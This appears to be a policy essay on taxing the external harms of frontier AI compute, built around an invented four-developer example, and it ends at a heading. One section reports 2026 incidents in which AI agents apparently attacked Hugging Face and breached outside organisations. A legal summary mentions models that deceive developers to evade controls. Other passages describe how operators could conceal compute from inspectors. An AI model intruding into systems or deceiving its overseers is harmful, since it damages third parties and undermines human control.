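# Governing AI compute use when regulators cannot observe each developer's contribution to harm

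## What must a regulator know to tax the harm done by AI compute?

Frontier compute is the computing power used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that develop these models, or developers, earn the revenue from them, but part of the harm the models do falls on other people. The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to that harm. This tax is hard to set because the regulator has to know how much harm each developer's compute does, and for frontier AI much of that knowledge is missing.

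### Compute and the harm it does to others

Developers use compute both to train a model and to deploy it. In training, the model learns from large amounts of data while thousands of specialised chips perform vast numbers of arithmetic steps, which engineers count as floating-point operations. In deployment, many copies of the trained model run at once to serve users. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can govern AI more effectively through compute than through data or algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical, a few firms dominate their production, and large data centres are hard to hide. They also warned that compute alone does not determine what a model can do, and that some small-scale uses of compute could pose major risks.

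An externality is a harm or benefit that an activity causes to people who are not party to it and that its price does not reflect. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, whose *The Economics of Welfare* described cases in which one person, while serving a paying customer, also does "uncharged disservices" to third parties who cannot obtain compensation. The best-known example is factory smoke, which damages a town's buildings and makes its residents spend more on washing and artificial light, while none of these expenses appear in the factory's accounts.

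*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) applies the same idea to AI. Households near data centres may pay more for electricity and water. When a model makes cyberattacks cheaper, the victims bear the losses while the developer keeps the gains from the model. The risk of a catastrophe, such as losing human control over AI systems or someone using them to build a biological weapon, falls on everybody, including people not yet born. The paper surveys arguments and does not measure these harms, but it shows how varied they are, and a single tax on AI would have to price them all.

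### How a Pigouvian tax works

A Pigouvian tax on an activity equals the extra harm that one more unit of it does to others. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) explains the reasoning using oil tankers and cranes, and the same reasoning applies to compute. Let *x* be the compute a developer uses and *b*(*x*) the developer's private benefit from it after paying for chips and power. Let *y* be the expected harm to others from one more unit of that developer's compute.

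Without a tax, the developer keeps adding compute until the marginal benefit it gets from another unit, *b*′(*x*), falls to zero. But every unit beyond the point where *b*′(*x*) = *y* does more harm than good. With a tax of *t* per unit, the developer stops where *b*′(*x*) = *t*, so if the regulator sets *t* equal to *y*, the developer stops at the point that is best for society.

A tax is appealing partly because each developer works out for itself what compute is worth, so the regulator need not know. But the regulator does need to know *y*, which may differ between developers. One company may test its models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft, while another with the same number of chips does neither. *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing* (Diamond, 1973) shows that a uniform price can achieve the best outcome when everyone produces the same externality,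 but only a second-best outcome otherwise. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) states that, in a market with many products, the tax on each must equal that product's own marginal damage to achieve the best outcome. Pigou had earlier raised the same problem when some writers of his day proposed a special tax on income from foreign investment, because some of that investment helped to cause wars. He thought this unsatisfactory because the tax would also fall on investments that did no such harm.

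### An invented example with four developers

In an invented example, four developers each get a marginal private benefit of 10 − *x* from compute, where *x* is the number of units they use, so the marginal benefit falls steadily from 10 to zero at ten units. Two careful developers cause harm of 1 per unit, and two careless ones cause harm of 3 per unit. Benefit and harm are measured in the same unit of money.

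Without regulation, each developer uses 10 units, and the total harm is 2 × 10 × 1 + 2 × 10 × 3 = 80. At the optimum, each developer's marginal benefit equals its own harm per unit. For a careful developer, 10 − *x* = 1, which gives 9 units, and for a careless one, 10 − *x* = 3, which gives 7. Taxes of 1 per unit on careful developers and 3 per unit on careless ones produce these choices and reduce the total harm to 2 × 9 × 1 + 2 × 7 × 3 = 60. Some harm remains because the compute that causes it is worth more than the harm.

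The total private benefit of *x* units is 10*x* − *x*²/2, and with that formula the gain in welfare follows.

| | Each careful developer | Each careless developer | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit | 1 | 3 | |
| **Without regulation** | | | |
| Units used | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Private benefit | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Harm to others | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Benefit minus harm | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| **With individual taxes of 1 and 3** | | | |
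| Units used | 9 | 7 | 32 |
| Private benefit | 49.5 | 45.5 | 190 |
| Harm to others | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Benefit minus harm | 40.5 | 24.5 | 130 |

The table omits the tax payments because they only move money from developers to the state. Welfare is 120 without regulation and 130 at the optimum, and the two careless developers account for 9 of that difference of 10.

A result from Jacobsen and colleagues gives the same figure more quickly. They show that when demand responds linearly to taxes, and a tax on one product does not change the use of another, the welfare lost is proportional to the sum of the squared errors in the tax rates. In this example each unit of tax removes one unit of compute, so the loss is half that sum. With no tax, the errors are 1, 1, 3 and 3, their squares add up to 20, and the loss is 10. Because the errors are squared, large mistakes about the careless developers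 matter much more than small mistakes about the careful ones.

The example treats harm as a steady amount per unit of compute, whereas a catastrophe is a small chance of an enormous loss. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such events inherently speculative. The example also leaves out benefits to third parties, although Pigou ranked scientific research as the most important case of an unpaid service to others. If every unit of compute also brought outsiders a benefit of 1, the right tax on a careless developer would be 2, and a careful developer should pay nothing. Finally, the example leaves out rivalry. Each developer's benefit depends only on its own compute, so no developer loses customers or a technical lead by holding back.

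### Four things the regulator may not know

To charge taxes of 1 and 3, the regulator must know how much compute each developer uses and which developers are careless. If it does not know the harm per unit in advance, it could charge developers after harm occurs, but then it must know who caused the harm. It could also ask the developers, but then it depends on what they believe about their own risks and whether they will disclose it. A gap in any of these four kinds of knowledge prevents the regulator from taxing developers individually, and each gap does so at a different point.

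Suppose first that the regulator knows the harm per unit of compute but not how much compute each developer used, so it can set a tax rate but cannot calculate the bill. It can ask developers to report their use, but every unit that a careless developer leaves out of its return saves it 3, and a developer that could hide compute at no cost would go back to using all 10 units. Environmental regulators face the same problem with farms. *Ambient Pollution Control* (2023), a chapter of an environmental economics textbook, describes how fertiliser and animal waste run off many fields into the same lake. The regulator can measure the pollution in the lake but usually not the run-off from each farm, and because of the weather, even total run-off does not fully determine the state of the water. Compute is more promising to tax in this respect, at least in principle, because Sastry and colleagues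 say that inspectors can measure and verify it, though this leaves open how much regulators can measure today. Even with good meters, some ambiguity would remain because, as Faivre and Cen note, it is hard to separate a data centre's AI work from its other business.

A regulator that can measure each developer's compute use but not their harm per unit cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so it does not know what tax rate to set for each. In the four-developer example, compute use does not reveal who is careful, because all four developers value compute equally and use 10 units before any tax. Shavell shows that the best single rate in this situation is the average harm per unit. At that rate, careful developers cut their use too much and careless ones too little.

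A developer can also reduce its harm per unit of compute, but a tax that ignores this harm doesn't reward it for doing so. Suppose a careless developer could cut its harm from 3 to 1 by spending 1 per unit on safety work. This would save it 2 per unit under an individual tax, but nothing under a uniform tax on compute. In Shavell's model, firms that pay only for their level of activity take no precautions. Real firms also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, so they have some reason to take care even when the tax gives them none.

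Charging for harm after it has happened seems to avoid all this. Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it, whether or not they were at fault. The state then has to measure only the damage that has occurred. A careless developer that expects to pay for all the harm it does faces an expected bill of 3 per unit and uses 7 units, even though the regulator never learns the number 3.

Liability's weakness is that it requires tracing harm to the developer who caused it. Shavell notes that this may be hard, and that some harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit. If a victim's claim has a one-in-two chance of reaching the right developer, expected damages in the example fall to 0.5 per unit for careful developers and 1.5 for careless ones. The careful developers then use 9.5 units and the careless ones 8.5, and the welfare loss is 2.5. Courts could in theory double the damages to make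 up for the missed claims, but a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and the damages for a catastrophe would probably exceed that even without doubling.

No one knows how often legal claims over harm from AI would succeed. Faivre and Cen report that harm from false content is hard to attribute to particular outputs or platforms, and that harm from discrimination is hard to link to a particular system. Shavell conjectured that taxes suit air and water pollution, where the source is hard to prove but each unit does much the same damage whoever emits it. He thought liability suits accidents such as oil spills, where the danger varies a great deal between firms. Some AI harms may suit neither well, because developers differ widely in how dangerous they are and victims cannot say which developer was responsible.

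The regulator's remaining option is to ask each developer how much harm it does per unit. A developer may have test results and records of near misses that no outsider has seen, so its own estimate could be the best available. But it has no reason to answer honestly, because understating the harm lowers its tax. If a careless developer in the example admits to a harm of 3, it uses 7 units, pays 21 in tax and keeps 24.5. If it claims a harm of 1, it uses 9 units, pays 9 in tax and keeps 40.5, which is 16 more.

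Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, proves a general version of this. Because the harm falls on others, a developer cares about its report of that harm only insofar as the report affects how much compute it gets and what it pays. Two developers that value compute equally will therefore choose the same option from any price schedule, however different their harms. Kang's main model covers goods that benefit others, such as vaccines, but this step of the argument also holds for harms. The proof assumes that each person's payment depends only on their own consumption, so it does not cover schemes that base payments on the whole group's conduct or on harm discovered later.

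Beliefs also matter because a developer may be sincerely wrong about the harm it causes. A tax of 3 per unit limits a careless developer to 7 units even if it thinks its models are harmless. Liability restrains a developer only through the damages it expects to pay, so a careless developer that believes its harm is 1 per unit will use 9 units even if every victim is certain to be paid.

### Instruments that ask less of the regulator

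Several other instruments need less information than an individual tax, or different information. A compute tax charges for computing power used, regardless of the harm that use does. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the floating-point operations each company uses, data-centre electricity and carbon emissions as possible bases for such a tax. A ceiling legally limits compute or a class of deployments, and a related rule requires a developer to get approval before it goes ahead. Under a collective charge, which environmental economists call an ambient tax, each developer pays according to the whole group's total harm or use, so the regulator does not need individual figures.

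Other instruments put no price on compute and forbid nothing. An announced target is a level of use or care that a government publicly asks developers to meet but does not require. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing options or changing prices. The best-known nudge is the default, which is what happens if the chooser does nothing. Peer comparison means telling a developer, privately or publicly, how its conduct compares with that of similar developers. Developers can also agree to voluntary limits on their own compute, and a government can add a background threat, which is a penalty or mandatory rule that applies if the voluntary effort fails.

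## What can regulators observe about developers' compute and the harm it does?

By late 2026, European law entitled regulators to an estimate of the compute behind the largest AI models. Developers supplied the estimate, and no independent body could check it by technical means. Regulators knew less about how dangerous each unit of compute was. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems that year, developers traced the intrusions to their own agents, but outsiders sometimes did not learn of this for months. All four gaps in regulators' knowledge therefore exist, but some would be much easier to close than others.

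### How developers estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ways to estimate the compute that went into a model. One starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time *L* for which they ran in seconds, their peak speed *H* in operations per second, and the average share *U* of that peak speed that they reached:

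*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model was trained for 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at half that speed, training took 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 10²³ operations.

The other method starts from the model's design. A language model has many adjustable values, called parameters, and learns from text split into short pieces, called tokens. Training the most common type of large language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² operations.

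Neither method needs special equipment, but both need facts that usually only the developer has. Utilisation, the *U* in the first formula, is easy to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, gives an estimate of 4.6 × 10²³ operations for the larger model. The developer had measured utilisation while training its smaller model and found rates as high as 85% in one long stage. If it had assumed 30% throughout, its estimate would have been less than half as large. The difference did not matter in this case because both figures were far below any legal threshold for the riskiest models.

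The European Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate within 30% of the reported figure. In the four-developer example, an error of that size would cause only a small welfare loss under an individual tax. Suppose each developer's true use is 1.3 times what it reports. A careless developer then pays 3 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.3, per unit it really uses and chooses 7.7 units instead of 7. The welfare loss across all four developers is about 0.5, compared with 10 with no tax. If true use were 2.2 times reported use, which is the gap between the two *Thomson* estimates, the loss would be about 3. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for a tax, as long as developers do not deliberately understate their use by much more than this.

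A tax would also need a wider count than the one the Commission asks for. Its guidelines cover compute that adds to a particular model's abilities, including compute used to generate private training data that the developer later discards. They exclude safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach another model (distillation). These exclusions make some sense for judging one model, but a company's total compute use is larger than the sum of its models' figures.

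### What the law requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips to large training runs well in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. It must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer estimated it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

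California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other modifications. A developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require these reports to include the amount of compute, so a Californian regulator may learn that a model exceeded the threshold without learning by how much. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change these definitions, considering among other things whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

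New York's RAISE Act had produced no evidence by late 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the European, American and British approaches and found that all of them rely on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant training runs. Ansari still thinks the American order showed that governments can administer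 such reporting, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead.

### What chip makers, cloud providers and power meters reveal

Regulators can observe total frontier compute more easily than each developer's share. Only a few firms make the chips, so regulators can use their sales records to estimate an upper limit on the whole industry's computing power. But many of those chips go to cloud companies, which rent them to several developers and to customers outside frontier AI. A developer may also rent from more than one cloud company and own some chips. In the four-developer example, a regulator could know that the industry uses about 40 units without knowing whether any one developer uses 10.

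Cloud providers come closest to filling this gap. Ansari rates their billing records as usable now, because providers already log which chips each customer uses and for how many hours. But each provider has records only for its own customers, and nobody routinely combines these records across providers or includes the chips that developers own. A customer can therefore stay below a reporting threshold by splitting its work among several providers.

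Providers can also try to work out what a customer is doing without looking at its data or code. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power consumption and network traffic, but the tests did not include customers who were trying to disguise their work. Regulators who know a data centre's total compute may still not know how it is used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of a data centre's compute on serving users when the whole site is working on one large training run. That lie could let the developer evade a threshold on training compute, but it would not lower the developer's tax if every unit of compute were taxed at the same rate.

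Electricity is the easiest thing to measure because utilities already meter it, but not all of it goes to AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether power used to produce search results counts as AI use if the results indirectly generate data that later trains a model. According to Ansari, power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and no published study has measured how often they would raise a false alarm.

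*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) analyses what an inspector could learn from a perfect, tamper-proof power meter. The inspector sees only total power, which depends on how many operations the chips perform, how much energy each operation takes and how much power goes to everything else. Suppose the meter shows 100 units of power and the operator declares 80 operations per second, each taking one unit, with the other 20 units going to cooling and other equipment. If the operator can perform each operation for 0.8 units without the inspector knowing, the same reading allows for 100 operations per second, and 20 of them could be secret. The operator controls the number formats and chip speeds that affect how much energy each operation takes. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran at all, so the paper's analysis has to assume that it did.

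### How mature the proposed verification methods are

Researchers have proposed several ways to check developers' figures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one called "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check parts of the register until the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For a tax, they would have to check until the remainder was too small to matter for the bill.

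The weak step is linking chip-hours to the work actually done. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, an operator might finish a job in fewer chip-hours while still producing the physical signals that inspectors expect from it, leaving the remaining hours free for other work. Inspectors can guard against this by assuming that the chips did as much work as they could. But then an honest operator whose chips ran less efficiently may be unable to account for computation that never happened.

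*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. A device would store a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of the traffic, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. The device exists only as a schematic design, and it would not establish whether the declared work complies with the rules.

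Counting operations on the chip itself would give the most direct measure. Some current chips have counters that track operations, but their makers designed them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an operator who wants to cheat. Ansari says purpose-built, tamper-resistant meters still need research. One estimate in the paper is that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had begun in 2026, wide coverage would arrive between 2032 and 2034.

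Most of these methods are meant for treaties between rival states, where each side expects the other to cheat and wants to keep its secrets. A government that regulates companies on its own territory has an easier task because it can demand invoices, power bills and cloud records, and punish false returns as it does with other taxes. I expect legal access to existing records to narrow the gap in compute data much sooner than new chips could.

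### Why compute is a weakening guide to harm

Even an accurate compute figure is useful only if it helps regulators judge harm. Sastry and colleagues had already cautioned against relying on compute alone. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still defended compute as a first filter because regulators can measure it before a model exists and use it to decide which models deserve a closer look. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support fixed thresholds.

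A year later, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that researchers still had no consensus. Some favoured compute thresholds, while others wanted to avoid them or use them only together with closer measures of risk. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A compute threshold can work as a filter if it catches most of the dangerous models, even if it also catches many harmless ones. A Pigouvian tax requires knowing the harm per unit, and even defenders of thresholds do not claim that compute measures this.

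Three developments have weakened the link. The first is greater algorithmic efficiency, which lets developers produce the same abilities with less compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the improvement at around 400% a year. Even if methods improve only fourfold each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the harm per unit of compute also rises over those two years, and a tax rate that was right at the start would become too low.

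Companies also keep using more compute, so more models cross a fixed threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold can therefore miss a capable model trained with little compute while catching many models that are no longer near the frontier.

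Developers have also shifted compute from training to running models. A model can produce several answers to the same question and choose the best, or work through a problem at greater length before answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that does this extra work. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a developer could stay far below a training threshold and still offer users the same ability. Ansari found that the European, American and British rules all based obligations on training compute, and none on compute used to run models. A tax on all compute would count this use, provided somebody reported it.

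Third, developers now do more of their training after pre-training, the first long run on general text. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a measure can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute used to run models have since become more important. Ball adds that many thresholds written before these "reasoning" models appeared would have missed them, even though the models were plainly at the frontier.

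In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had trained GPT-5, the newer and better model, with less compute than GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed the weaker one higher. One pair of models from one company does not show that compute no longer matters. Over a longer period, the compute used to train frontier models has grown greatly, and much of the improvement in AI has come with it.

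Training compute also doesn't measure how people use a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that training compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't account for how a model spreads through the economy. A model with millions of users and access to their email can do harm that an identical model in a closed laboratory cannot. Data on use would help, but *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* observes that such data may be difficult to collect, while training compute is easier to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk.

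Regulators also cannot use the European classification to identify careful developers. A company may argue that its model should be exempt from the stricter rules because it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission does not accept the argument that the company has made a highly capable model safe, with good reason, since the company might later weaken its safeguards. But a careful developer and a careless one with equally capable models therefore receive the same label, and the regulator needs other evidence to distinguish a developer that causes harm of 1 per unit from one that causes harm of 3.

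A regulator might look at the whole company instead of each model. Ball favours this because developers update their models almost weekly, while the company and its safety practices last longer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, however, describes general thresholds for developers as undesirable under current conditions. California combined the two approaches by setting a compute threshold for models and a revenue threshold for the companies that face the heaviest duties. Looking at companies would suit an individual tax, since a company would have to pay it anyway, but the regulator would still have to judge how careful each company is.

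Direct tests of models are probably a better guide to danger than compute. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, but Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with the developers, who could withdraw. To convert a test result into expected harm in pounds or dollars per unit of compute, a regulator would also have to estimate how likely the dangerous behaviour is outside the test and how much it would cost.

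### Can anyone tell who caused the harm?

The incidents of 2026 show that harm can sometimes be traced to a developer. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). On 26 August, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an outside investigation, which reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (METR, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

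Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly. The tests went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, OpenAI told Australia about access in June to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Both companies later paused some of their work.

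In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the developer ran the agents itself and could search its own records. An outsider might have seen the damage but would have found it much harder to prove its source. These cases don't indicate how often attribution succeeds, because they exclude intrusions that nobody traced to an AI developer. Tracing would also be harder if someone had downloaded a model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer keeps no records.

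For liability, a delay of two or three months in finding the cause matters less than failing to find it, because the victim can still sue afterwards. The delay is more serious for a regulator who wants to prevent a repeat, or for a victim who needs to secure a breached system.

Reporting laws only partly solve the problem of observing harm. California's Senate Bill 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require either death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk. Under this wording, a developer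 might not have to report an intrusion that injures nobody and causes modest damage, even if it is a useful warning of something worse. The deadlines also run from discovery, so a developer that does not look for incidents has longer to report them.

Other harms leave no records to search. Suppose four developers each shorten their safety testing because they fear that another will release a model first. An accident becomes more likely at all four companies. If one had slowed down, the other three would still have felt pressure from each other and might have hurried just as much. Each developer can therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that its own haste made little difference, even though their combined haste made a large one. Even with full access to every company's records, a regulator would have no clear way to divide this harm among them.

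### What developers believe about their own risks

Regulators have only limited access to what developers think about risk. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This may deter developers from lying about risks they know of, but it doesn't prevent sincere mistakes.

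Developers can black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the full versions for five years. An accurate summary may still leave out the test result that would most interest a regulator. Paying developers to disclose more is one possible response, but the existing laws rely mostly on duties and penalties.

The table below shows what others can observe about each gap as of late 2026. It splits attribution into two rows because an intrusion and a race between companies leave very different evidence.

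| Gap | What is observable | Who observes it | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Estimated training compute of models above the EU threshold; chip-hours rented; electricity used by whole sites | Developers, cloud providers and utilities | EU notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to; providers have billing data almost at once, but regulators need legal access |
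| Harm per unit | Training compute as a rough filter; test results; summaries of risk assessments | Mainly developers, with some outside evaluators | Often around a model's release; real use may reveal more later |
| Who caused a traceable harm | Damage to the victim and records of what the agents did | Victims may notice the damage; developers hold the records | About a week for OpenAI to trace the Hugging Face attack; about three months before it told Australia of the Medicare access |
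| Who caused a diffuse harm | At best, a change in the conduct of the whole industry | No single observer | Possibly never for each developer's share |
| What a developer believes | Published frameworks and confidential summaries | The developer, which chooses much of what to disclose | Yearly reviews of frameworks; summaries normally every three months in California |

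## Can a tax on compute stand in for a tax on harm?

Regulators can get figures for compute much sooner than figures for harm, so a tax on compute is the obvious substitute for a tax on harm. In the four-developer example, a single rate achieves four-fifths of the gain from taxes set for each developer. A real tax could do much worse, because that result depends on how much developers differ in harm per unit of compute.

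### Taxing the input and billing the supplier

When a government cannot measure a harm, it can tax something that helps to cause it. To reduce farm run-off, for example, it can tax every bag of fertiliser. Farmers then buy less, and less reaches the water. But a farmer who keeps fertiliser well away from streams pays the same tax per bag as one who does not.

A compute tax works the same way, and the government need not collect it from developers. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With a sales tax, the customer is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. A cloud provider could likewise add a compute tax to every invoice. A developer that rented from three providers would pay the tax to all three, so splitting its work would not lower its tax bill. The tax authority would need to know how much compute each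 provider sold but not who used it, which closes the first information gap for rented compute.

Developers that own their chips receive no invoice for the compute they use. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on purchased compute would encourage large firms to build their own data centres, and they suggest taxing internal use as well. This tax would have to be a charge per unit, since a company that supplies itself has no sale price to tax. Someone would have to count the units, so the problem of observing what developers do would partly return for these firms.

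Collecting the tax from chip makers would cover both groups, and there are only a few chip makers. But it would tax capacity rather than use. If a chip can do 1,000 units of work in its life and the average harm is 2 per unit, a tax of 2,000 matches the harm only if the chip is always busy. If the chip is idle half the time, its owner pays 4 for each unit of work. Once the owner has paid, the tax gives them no reason to run the chip less. Chips sold before the tax began would also escape it unless the government taxed existing stocks.

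A tax on compute changes what developers do only if it raises the price they pay. Suppose chip makers cannot expand production for a year or two and already charge as much as buyers will pay. The tax would then come out of the chip makers' profits, and developers would use as much compute as before. If chip makers passed half of the tax on to developers, developers would behave as if the rate were half as high.

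### A single rate in the four-developer example

The best single rate in the example is the average harm per unit, which is 2. Each developer adds compute until 10 − *x* = 2, so all four use 8 units.

| With a uniform tax of 2 | Each careful developer | Each careless developer | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Private benefit | 48 | 48 | 192 |
| Harm to others | 8 | 24 | 64 |
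| Benefit minus harm | 40 | 24 | 128 |
| Tax paid | 16 | 16 | 64 |

The uniform tax cuts harm from 80 to 64 and raises welfare from 120 to 128. Individual taxes would raise welfare to 130, so the uniform tax reduces the welfare loss from 10 to 2. Total compute is 32 units, the same as with individual taxes. The remaining loss arises because each careful developer uses one unit too few and each careless one uses one too many. The tax is also unfair, because careful developers pay twice the harm they cause while careless ones pay two-thirds of theirs.

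The regulator needs only a rough estimate of the average harm per unit. Any tax rate between 0 and 4 leaves society better off than no tax. At a rate of 4, everyone cuts back to 6 units and welfare is 120, the same as without regulation.

The spread of harm across developers matters more. If *m* is the average harm per unit and *v* its variance (the average squared distance from *m*), the best uniform tax removes this share of the loss:

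*m*² ÷ (*m*² + *v*)

This follows from the rule that the loss grows with the square of each error in the tax rate. In the example, *m* is 2 and *v* is 1, so the tax removes 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, of the loss. If two developers caused no harm and the other two caused harm of 4 per unit, the average would still be 2, but the tax would remove half the loss. If three were harmless and one caused harm of 8 per unit, it would remove a quarter. A compute tax is therefore a good substitute when developers are about equally dangerous, but a poor one when a single developer accounts for most of the harm.

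How strongly developers respond to price affects what the tax achieves but not the best rate. Suppose each unit of tax removed half a unit of compute instead of a whole one. A tax of 2 would leave each developer using 9 units and total harm at 72. It would cut the loss from 5 to 1, still an 80% reduction, but the loss without the tax would be smaller to begin with.

A flat tax on compute does not reward safety work. Faivre and Cen discuss a variant in which the government lowers the tax for developers whose systems do well on safety benchmarks. In the example, the regulator could charge 1 to developers that pass and 3 to the rest. But if one careless developer passed the test without becoming any safer, it would use 9 units instead of 7, and the loss would be 2, the same as under the uniform tax. If both careless developers did so, the loss would be 4. The lower rate is therefore worth offering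 only if the test is hard to game, and Faivre and Cen warn that regulators would have to keep updating the test to prevent gaming.

### What the proposals would tax, and why

Faivre and Cen compare three ways to tax the burden that data centres place on power and water supplies. A tax on tokens, or on paid access to a model, would reach the model's users but miss the compute used to train it. A tax on data-centre compute would cover both training and use. A tax on electricity and water, which utilities already meter, would also cover both, but it would fall on data-centre operators, who might not pass it on to AI developers. The paper does not recommend one of the three, and suggests that governments may need to combine several.

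Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could raise money if AI replaced most human work and so removed most of the wages they now tax. They class a compute tax as a tax on capital, because chips and data centres are equipment that firms invest in, and a token tax as a tax on consumption, provided businesses are exempt. They prefer the token tax while people remain the main consumers. Compute taxes become more useful in a later economy where autonomous AI systems own much of the capital and spend it on their own purposes. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4%.

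In *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, Jiang (2026) proposes a uniform tax on AI's carbon emissions, which are among its easiest harms to measure. This is a true Pigouvian tax, but it doesn't cover the danger from the models themselves. A developer that ran a dangerous model entirely on nuclear or solar power would pay little or nothing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) address that danger more directly by asking whether changing the price of compute would make an AI disaster less likely.

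| Source | What would be taxed or priced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Faivre and Cen | Tokens, data-centre compute, or electricity and water | Charge for data centres' burden on power and water supplies |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Tokens sold to consumers | Raise revenue as income from work declines |
| Korinek and Lockwood | Compute hardware | Raise revenue, mainly once autonomous AI systems hold much of the capital |
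| Jiang | Carbon emissions | Correct climate damage |
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute bought by competing developers | Reduce the risk of an AI disaster |

### Correcting harm and raising revenue

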